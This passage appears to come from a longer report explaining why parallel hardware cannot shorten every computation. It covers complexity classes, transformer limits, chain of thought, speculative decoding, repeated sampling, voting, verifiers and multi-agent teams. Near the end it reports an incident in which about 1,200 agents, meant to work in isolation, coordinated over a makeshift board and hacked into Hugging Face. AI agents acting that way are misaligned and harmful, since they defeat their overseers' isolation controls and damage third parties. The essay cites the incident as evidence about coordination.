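Larger batches, faster links and shallower models shorten the serial part of a training program, as did the move from recurrent networks to transformers. But some problems may have a serial part that no program can avoid, and a network designed for parallel machines may be unable to solve them.

### What many processors can shorten

Processors working in parallel can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds, instead of one at a time as in a running total. They add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500,000 results in pairs, and so on. Doubling the list adds only one round. Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NC. A problem of size n is in NC if a parallel machine can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

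The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. The most likely exceptions are the P-complete problems. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the final output of a circuit of logic gates, given its input values. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but if a million of them form a single chain, this takes a million rounds, and nobody knows a general method that takes far fewer.

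Any problem in P can be translated into a circuit value problem, and the translation runs fast in parallel. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

Even if the conjecture is true, parallel hardware can help with P-complete problems. If the million gates form 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates each, 1,000 processors can evaluate them in 1,000 rounds, a thousandfold speedup. More processors would not reduce the number of rounds, which is limited by the circuit's depth, the length of the longest chain of gates in which each gate needs the previous one's output.

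### One pass through a transformer

A transformer with 100 layers sends its data through all of them whether the prompt has ten words or 100,000. A longer prompt means more arithmetic in each layer, but the chips can do it in parallel. The chain of dependent operations therefore hardly grows with the length of the prompt if the model has to answer immediately.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. A threshold gate can have any number of inputs, so it can count across the whole prompt in one step. The class TC0 contains the problems these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They proved that a single pass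 through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the number of digits in its internal arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length.

TC0 lies inside NC and is probably much smaller. Nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. If one does, no single pass can solve a P-complete problem at every input size. One P-complete problem is deciding whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction.

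Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limit applies beyond transformers. Their parallelism tradeoff is that "any model architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will obey limitations similar to it". If so, the parallelism that lets a laboratory train a network on thousands of chips would also limit what the network can compute in one pass. They also mention that the restriction might help networks learn, but they have no evidence for this.

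The theorem concerns exact answers to arbitrarily long questions, so a large transformer may still solve any of these problems at the lengths that people use. It also does not cover models that read their own output. Within those limits, it has held up well. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer directly inside TC0.

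### Five balls and a list of swaps

Suppose five numbered balls stand in a row, and someone swaps the balls in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The row changes from 12345 to 32145, then 32541, then 34521, so ball 5 ends up in third place. Mathematicians call this composing permutations. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that programs that exchange the values of variables have the same structure, as do stories whose characters trade possessions.

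Some tasks of this kind are easy to do in parallel. A network can tell whether a light is on after a list of flips by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd. With the balls, the order of the swaps matters, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. The problem belongs to NC1, the part of NC that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that with five or more objects, it is as hard as any problem in NC1, because every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most computer scientists believe, no fixed number of transformer layers can handle swap lists of every length.

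Processors can combine the swaps in pairs, just as they add numbers, and reduce a list of 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. The necessary depth grows very slowly with the length of the list. Several papers misleadingly call this problem inherently serial or sequential. Ten rounds could fit into a transformer with 100 layers, so the theorem does not rule out such a model tracking 1,000 swaps in one pass, although the model may not learn the method in training.

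### Recurrent networks and their successors

A recurrent network keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates after each token. The state can record the current order of the balls, so one layer is enough for a list of any length. But the update for the thousandth token has to wait for the 999 before it. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) cites the transformer's ability to avoid this wait in training as a key reason for its rapid adoption.

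State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, were an attempt to combine both advantages. They keep a state but allow only linear updates, which multiply the old state by a matrix and add a term that depends on the new token. Two consecutive linear updates equal one linear update, so chips can combine them in pairs. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba nevertheless lie in TC0, like transformers. In their experiments, none of S4, Mamba and transformers learned to compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations with a fixed number of layers, whereas a recurrent network did so with one layer.

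This fits the parallelism tradeoff, but later designs gained power while giving up little parallelism. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed DeltaNet and RWKV-7, which use linear updates with richer matrices. These networks can solve problems that probably lie outside TC0, including the ball problem. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the theoretical overhead in parallel running time is only about a factor of three.

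Nonlinear recurrent networks probably need 16 to 20 times the depth at those lengths, but they can solve harder problems. When Merrill and colleagues trained networks to tell whether two points in a graph were connected, only the nonlinear ones did well.

Danieli and colleagues at Apple found a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel. Their software guesses the states for all the tokens at once, replaces each nonlinear update with a linear approximation near the guess, solves the linear version in parallel, and repeats with the improved guess. Three rounds were always enough in practice, although the worst case takes as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make the method useless. It was up to 665 times as fast as processing the tokens in order. The largest networks had 7 billion parameters and predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

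To keep the method practical, they had simplified the networks' updates. If three rounds of correction can reproduce a computation, that computation used little of the serial depth available to it. The result suggests that predicting ordinary text rarely needs a long chain of nonlinear updates, but it doesn't provide a fast method for problems that need one.

### Writing down the steps

A transformer can perform more steps in sequence, without a change to its design, by writing out intermediate results before its answer. Researchers call these written results a chain of thought. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 layer computations in sequence.

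Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using clock arithmetic to keep the numbers small. They proved that, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer these problems directly at every length unless its size grows faster than any fixed power of the length. But a transformer of fixed width needs only five layers to write out the solution to an arithmetic expression one operation at a time, and only four to write out the solution to the equations. In experiments on these and two other tasks, models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on worked solutions learned to produce them, and could also solve problems longer than those in training.

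Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T steps. At each step, the transformer looks up the earlier outputs it needs and writes down the output of one gate. With enough steps, it can therefore solve even the circuit value problem.

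Li and colleagues also trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement could do the task, but they had also received more information in training. To control for this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading their own predictions back. Those models still failed, so the benefit came from feeding each result into the next step.

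How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. The table gives the results that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, under some technical assumptions about the transformer.

| Written steps for a question of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Slightly more at best, with no known example |
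| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the orders of five balls |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Every problem in P |

A few sequential steps add little because parallel hardware can replace them. If a model writes ten tokens, each either yes or no, there are 1,024 possible chains. A machine could check them all at once and keep the one in which each token is what the model would write after the earlier tokens. With 1,000 such tokens, there are about 10^301 chains, far too many to check.

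These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters, but do not guarantee that training will find those parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that the number of steps in the last row is probably impractical for a large model.

Writing out intermediate steps partly avoids the parallelism tradeoff. A transformer can train on all the tokens of an existing worked solution in parallel, and has to produce tokens one by one only when it answers a question. Reinforcement learning loses some of this advantage because the model must first write its own attempts, one token at a time.

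However, there are sometimes quicker ways to add depth than writing. A model that writes down every arrangement takes 1,000 steps to work through 1,000 swaps, but repeatedly combining the swaps in pairs takes ten rounds. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, could make better use of this pairing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looping can match any deterministic computation done with the same number of written steps, and can do more when that number is proportional to log n.

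### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) generalise from these results. They argue that more parallel compute is not enough for many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change, and that progress on them requires more sequential steps. They criticise work on scaling laws for reporting compute as a single number, as though a wide network and a deep one were interchangeable.

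They reserve "inherently serial" for problems outside NC, so the five-ball problem does not qualify. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which a row of black and white cells changes according to eight rules. Patterns in the row can imitate any computer program, so predicting a cell many rounds ahead is P-complete. Idealised billiard balls can also imitate a computer through their collisions, so predicting physical systems exactly is difficult for the same reason.

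Running a model for longer does not necessarily add serial depth. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with noise and remove it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network used in each round lies in TC0, the whole process also stays in TC0, even with unlimited rounds. The proof assumes the network is well trained and the complexity of the output does not grow with the problem. In practice, extra rounds also stop improving results fairly early. One diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

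Their experimental evidence for the hypothesis comes from other researchers. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many parameters. This is good evidence that width is a poor substitute for depth in that task, but it does not show that walking is outside NC, because both networks had a fixed depth. Sequential compute also did better in tests of longer reasoning on mathematics and science questions.

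The argument about school mathematics is weaker. Liu and colleagues compare solving word problems to evaluating circuits of arithmetic operations, which is P-complete. But P-completeness describes how hard a problem becomes as it grows without limit, and a school problem has only a few steps. Even a long calculation may need few sequential steps. If each intermediate result is used only once, as in an ordinary written expression, processors can evaluate separate parts at the same time.

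*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) supports the hypothesis and suggests that repeatedly improving and debugging code may require serial models. But it also notes that training them is close to the worst case for current hardware, which is built for parallel work.

### Typical cases, approximate answers and stored results

A problem can be P-complete even if only some cases of it are hard. Most circuits that people care about may be shallow, and most rows of cells may settle into patterns that a program can predict without simulating every round. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and the three rounds of correction in *ParaRNN* show that a practical computation can be much easier than its worst case.

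Liu and colleagues also accept that an approximate answer may be good enough. A robot deciding where to step does not need to know the exact position of every object a minute later, so its planner can look only a few seconds ahead. But they also constructed decision problems in which, if NC is smaller than P, even choosing nearly the best action is inherently serial.

A network can also store the results of earlier work. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table does not need to add seven eights together, and a model can recall a theorem whose proof took mathematicians years. Training is a long sequential process, but the trained network can use its results in a single pass. This matters a great deal in practice because many questions resemble ones that somebody has already answered.

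Storing precomputed results is a poor substitute for computing steps when the questions are new. There are ten ways to swap two of five balls, so a table of the results of every sequence of six swaps needs a million entries. With this table, a model could process six swaps at a time and cut the number of steps by a factor of six. Processing seven at a time would take ten million entries. The ball problem has a better shortcut, but for a problem without one, each further reduction in steps per question requires multiplying the memory.

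### The argument from brains

Brains seem to be a counterexample to any claim that intelligence needs long chains of sequential steps. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can recognise a picture in about half a second. So the brain must do this in roughly a hundred sequential steps, with vast numbers of neurons working in parallel. This became known as the hundred-step rule.

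The rule is good evidence that a computation of low depth can do a lot. A large transformer also has about a hundred layers, so the fixed depth of a single pass is no reason to expect it to do poorly at recognising things or understanding a sentence.

But people need much longer than half a second to prove a theorem or plan a building, even though their brains work in parallel. At Feldman's rate, an hour of thought allows about 720,000 sequential steps, and people working on hard problems spend many hours and write down intermediate results. Brains also depend on years of learning and on a long evolution in which each generation had to follow the one before.

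The comparison suggests that serial depth need not keep machines slower than people. If each step took a chip nine microseconds, the minimum that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for a matrix multiplication, 720,000 steps would take less than seven seconds. The comparison is rough because a neuron's response and a matrix multiplication are very different operations. Still, a machine could go through a chain of thought much faster than a person, even if adding processors could not shorten the chain.

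## Running a trained model: longer reasoning and parallel attempts

How fast a model works through a chain of thought depends on how quickly it produces each token. Adding chips does much less to speed up a single user's answer than to increase the number of users a company can serve at once. Because one user's question does not depend on another's, the company can load a copy of the model onto each new group of chips and send each copy its own users, so twice as many chips give about twice as many answers per hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate from October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, each using a frontier model.

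### The time for one token

The chips can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. But *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that generating an answer of n tokens takes n sequential steps, however much parallel hardware is available.

During each step, a chip usually spends far more time reading from memory than calculating. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes the time per token on one chip to be the longer of two times:

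reading time = bytes of parameters / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × number of users / arithmetic speed

An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. It therefore takes 4.8 milliseconds to read a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, while the arithmetic for one user's next token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. Since one read can serve many answers, the chip can handle about 300 users in the same time as one. Beyond that, every extra user slows the others down. Long conversations reduce the saving, because the chip also has to read a separate set of stored numbers for each conversation's earlier tokens.

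Tensor parallelism shortens the reading time, because each chip reads only its own piece of the model, but it adds exchanges between the chips. For G chips, Erdil estimates

time per token = R/G + 2ht(√G − 1)

where R is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, h is the number of exchanges per token, and t is the delay between neighbouring chips, about one microsecond. The table applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and four exchanges per layer. The model is too large for the memory of a single H100, so the first row is hypothetical.

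| H100s | Reading (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 19.6 | 51 |

As in Gunther's law, the speed peaks and then falls, so using more than 26 chips would make this model slower. The speeds in the last two rows are too low, since a large group of chips could use a better network layout than the ring the formula assumes. In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served a model of this size at about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the predicted maximum. Erdil also calculates that running at top speed costs about three times as much per token as running as cheaply as possible.

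The top speed depends on the model's design. Google's PaLM computes two parts of each layer side by side instead of one after the other, which can halve the number of exchanges. In the example above, that would raise the top speed to about 360 tokens per second.

### Speculative decoding

When a chip serves only a few users, most of its arithmetic units are idle while it reads the model's parameters. Speculative decoding, described in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), uses the idle units to check several guessed tokens at once. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens. The large model then processes them all in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probabilities at every position.

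The software always accepts a guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the draft model gave a token 60% and the large model gives it 45%, the software accepts it three times out of four. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did. Leviathan and colleagues proved that the resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone.

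The expected gain follows from the acceptance rate, α. Suppose that the draft model makes γ guesses and that the software accepts each with probability α, independently of the others. Every round produces at least one token, because the large model supplies one itself. It produces a second if the first guess is right, which has probability α, and a third if the first two are right, which has probability α². So on average

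tokens per round = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, a round takes 1 + γc, and

speedup = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γc))

The table shows the result for an acceptance rate of 80% and a draft model that takes no time.

| Guesses per round | Speedup | Arithmetic per token, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
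| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − α), or 5 in this case. This is Amdahl's ceiling with the acceptance rate, α, in place of the parallel share. Later guesses rarely help because one rejection discards every guess after it.

On a translation task, a draft model with 77 million parameters made an 11-billion-parameter model 2.6 times as fast. A draft model ten times as large had a higher acceptance rate, 71% instead of 62%, but took so long to generate tokens that it made the 11-billion-parameter model only 1.4 times as fast.

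Software can avoid some of this waste by checking a tree of guesses, with several alternatives at each position. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, proved that the expected number of tokens per round then grows at most logarithmically with the number of tokens the large model can check at once. For example, suppose two tokens are always equally likely to come next. Covering every possible continuation for ten tokens takes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 guesses, and covering an eleventh takes another 2,048. The proof assumes that drafting takes no time and that text is equally unpredictable everywhere. In real text, some stretches are nearly certain, and speculation helps most there.

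Speculation also uses idle arithmetic capacity that could serve other users. *Exstill* (2026), which describes a chip for fast generation, notes that a checking pass takes longer as more users share the hardware. If a round yields 4.4 tokens but its checking pass takes twice as long as an ordinary step, the speedup is at most 2.2. A company with a full server therefore has to choose between serving more people and serving each of them faster.

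### Many attempts at one question

Extra chips can also improve an answer without making it arrive sooner, by having the model attempt the same question many times. The attempts do not depend on each other, so with enough chips, 100 of them take no longer than the slowest one. If each succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

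1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of its independent attempts is correct is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

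If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being solved, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. The actual rise was much slower because the chances differed so much between problems. The first attempts solve most of the easy ones, and the rest of the budget goes to problems on which each attempt has only a tiny chance. So although the probability of failing on any one problem falls exponentially, coverage of the whole set rises slowly. Brown and colleagues fitted it with

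coverage = exp(ak^b)

where a and b are negative, so that the logarithm of coverage follows a power law. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures has b of about −0.21. By that curve, 2,500 attempts would solve 70% of the faults and 25,000 would solve 80%.

The formula fitted less well for formal mathematical proofs. Some models did not improve at all, because repetition cannot help if the chance of success is practically zero. Models in the Pythia family, for example, solved no problems from a programming contest even with 10,000 attempts.

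Coverage also counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was right. On a set of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when software had to pick one answer without knowing the solution, the best method's score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

### Voting

The simplest way to choose among parallel attempts is to take the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, a vote among a few attempts may pick a wrong answer, but a vote among a thousand almost certainly picks the right one. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

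Rare correct answers raise coverage but don't win the vote, so with enough attempts the voting score settles at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. Brown and colleagues found that the score levelled off at around 100 attempts.

Asking different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of the vote's shortfall must come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, but the models would still share errors if they were all equally good.

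*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) makes the same distinction between random errors, which voting averages out, and systematic ones, which it reinforces. In one test, models checked altered mathematical solutions, and one model's score fell from 76% to 32% with voting. If these scores are shares of correct answers, voting alone cannot explain the drop. A large vote can get a question wrong only if the model answers it correctly at most half the time, so a model that averages 76% should still win the vote on at least 52% of questions. The experiment may also have changed how the model produced its answers.

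### Checking

With a reliable checker, the correct answer doesn't have to be the most common one, because one correct attempt in 10,000 is enough. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics, and a good set of tests comes close for programs. But even a small error rate matters when correct answers are rare. If 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those plus 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

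Brown and colleagues found such faults in widely used tests. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests produced different results for the same program. On 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

Nor do a checker's mistakes average out over many attempts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied automatic marking of eight answers to each mathematics question and found a correlation of 0.53 between the marking errors within a group. They were most alike for answers with a complicated form, such as fractions and square roots, which the checker tended to misread every time. Eight answers carried only as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones. The standard formula for this is

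effective number = k / (1 + ρ(k − 1))

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.53, the effective number never exceeds 1.9, however many answers the model writes.

This is Amdahl's formula with the correlation in place of the serial fraction. The resemblance is purely mathematical, because no processor waits for another. The attempts can all finish at once and still make the same mistake. A different model or a different kind of test might help, but a faster network between the chips would not.

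Checking also takes time and money. If a person needs ten minutes to review each program, reviewing 100 attempts takes nearly 17 hours, even if the model wrote them all in a minute. With a single reviewer, Amdahl's reasoning applies to the whole procedure, because generating the programs faster would barely shorten it. But several reviewers can divide the work, so the limit is usually the cost of checking.

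Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that cost in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* by testing five inexpensive models on the same 100 programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the models solved 419 of the 500 cases. When each model wrote three programs and then judged which was best, the total fell to 376, mostly because the models often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most of the examples supplied with the problem raised it to 453, where the maximum possible was 457, the number of cases in which at least one of the three programs was right. Choosing this way was also 12% to 49% cheaper than using the model as a judge.

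The advantage disappeared on mathematics problems, which come without such examples. On the same sets of answers, judging was right in 186 of 292 cases and voting in 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Longer reasoning

A model can instead spend the extra compute on one long chain of thought, which researchers call sequential test-time compute. This can supply the serial depth that some problems need, but more chips cannot shorten the chain, so Amdahl's law applies directly. At 236 tokens per second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 42 seconds and one of a million takes over an hour.

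An influential 2024 study by Snell and colleagues found, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, that a smaller model with more test-time compute could match or beat a larger one in mathematics, but only on questions the smaller model already solved some of the time. In Yang and colleagues' own tests with 2026 models, extra compute did not close the gap. The best inexpensive model solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems with three attempts and a judge, at 18 cents per problem, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in a single attempt, at 10 cents per problem.

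*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes software that lengthens a model's chain of thought. The software prevents the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model reconsider. Scores rose as the software did this more often, up to a point.

Comparisons of longer reasoning and parallel attempts at equal token counts have given conflicting results. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered difficult science questions more accurately by repeatedly refining one answer than by voting among separate answers. The gap was 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. In mathematics, *Does Thinking More always help?* (2025) found that forcing three small reasoning models to keep thinking could lower their accuracy. With a total of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains gave about 22% higher accuracy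 than one forced chain. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a single chain also stopped improving, and a vote among 64 chains of up to 32,000 tokens did far better.

The experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict. The Qwen3 version tested had no special training in long reasoning, so a second look at its answer could still catch simple mistakes. The small reasoning models had already learned when to stop, and forcing them to continue could make them abandon a correct answer. A model reasoning at length can also get stuck on an early wrong idea, which a fresh attempt may avoid.

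The type of task also matters. Sinha and colleagues repeated their running-total experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model that answered each turn directly. They sampled enough answers to match the token use of a version that reasoned first, then chose among them by vote. Voting helped slightly, but far less than reasoning did, because the totals have to be worked out step by step and sampling more direct answers does not replace that work.

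More deliberation can also hurt performance when a model takes actions. Yang and colleagues had a DeepSeek model operate simulated apps and review its own work every two steps. It completed 55 of 160 tasks, down from 78 without the reviews. They also cite a study of agents in which more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and test.

Parallel chains finish sooner than a single chain with the same total number of tokens. At 100 tokens per second per chain, the 64 chains in *ParaThinker* would take about five minutes in parallel, while a single chain with the same total would take nearly six hours. Parallel attempts are therefore much better when time is limited, unless the problem needs the longer chain.

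### What a better score costs

Toby Ord, who proposed the scaling paradox, has also estimated the returns to test-time compute. In OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, he noticed that using about 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. The odds of a right answer therefore rose about 16-fold, or fourfold for each tenfold increase in compute. He found similar rises for other models and tests, though not for all. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same kind of logarithmic return by treating reasoning as a random search through a network of skills.

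If every problem had the same 20% chance of being solved on each attempt, and a perfect checker identified the correct answers, about seven attempts would raise the success rate to 80%. The factor of 100 is much larger partly because the problems differ in difficulty, as in the repeated-sampling experiments.

Ord worries that a company pays for this compute every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. He estimated that matching the gain with more reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much training compute. If so, further progress would make each answer much more expensive.

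Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that this burden is temporary because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, which is still equivalent to a fivefold drop per year. At 5- to 10-fold a year, a 100-fold increase in cost would disappear in two to three years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given test score had fallen very quickly in several fields.

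Epoch AI accepts that the trend may slow, and that tests may overstate the ability of small, cheap models that imitate larger ones. It also considers Ord's figure for reinforcement learning uncertain, because OpenAI had removed the compute numbers from its chart and better training methods can change the slope. The reply does not refute Ord's point that the newest abilities are expensive when they first appear. But part of the fall in cost comes from models that reach an answer in fewer tokens, which also reduces the number of serial steps.

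Spending per task is a poor guide to whether returns are diminishing, because the tasks have changed too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now use more compute partly because they complete larger tasks, just as people need more time for bigger jobs. In a related analysis, Redwood Research estimates that current models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the horizons have lengthened. Half of those attempts fail, so the real cost also includes finding the failures and redoing the work.

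## Many AI agents working at the same time

Chips that can run 100 attempts at one question can also run 100 agents on one project. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next action. Attempts at a question can run independently, but agents on a project have to divide the work, and what one finds may change what another should do.

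Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that large numbers of agents can work well in parallel. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The speedup in research would depend on how many of those millions had useful work to do.

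### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team had an orchestrator, an agent that assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralized team, all the agents exchanged messages in rounds of debate. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its agents also exchanged some messages directly.

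The experiments covered six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so the agents in a team had to share the number of steps that a single agent could use alone. The table shows average success rates on four of the sets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
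|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and ran out of steps before it had gathered enough information. A team of agents could research several aspects of a company at once.

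Crafting an object in Minecraft left agents little work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralized team of three, only the third agent did necessary work. The first researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Amdahl's law predicts no gain from extra workers on a sequential task, but no loss either. The losses in this experiment came from coordination, as in Gunther's law, and from splitting the budget among agents. A better orchestrator would have given the whole crafting task to one agent and left the others idle. The experiment also measured success rather than speed, so it tests how well agents divide a fixed amount of work and provides little evidence about what happens when a laboratory adds more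 agents.

On software bugs, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent, and on command-line tasks teams ranged from 2% better to 19% worse. These two sets had only 20 tasks per configuration, so one task changes a score by five percentage points. Across all six sets, Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

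### Teams of different sizes

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of adding workers. Its title refers to the book in which Fred Brooks set out his law about late software projects. The experiments varied the number of engineering agents building an application. The number of tokens each agent processed fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams, while the total kept growing.

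If the agents all work at once and token use is a proxy for time, this is the curve that Gunther's law describes, with the shortest running time at eight workers. The formula gives that minimum if each added agent adds coordination time equal to about 1.6% of the job. A cluster with a coordination overhead of one part in a million, as in the earlier example, would reach its minimum at about 1,000 processors.

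But tokens are only a rough substitute for time, and they do not measure the quality of the application. A team of 20 might use more tokens per agent and still build something better. The optimum of eight agents was also found with one particular way of organising them.

Much larger groups can share information, sometimes when they are not supposed to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the company Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that a thousand agents can coordinate without a human manager, but we can't tell from it how much faster they were than a dozen would have been.

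### Duplicated effort

Economists have a standard way to allow for researchers who repeat each other's work. They assume that research output is proportional to

N^λ

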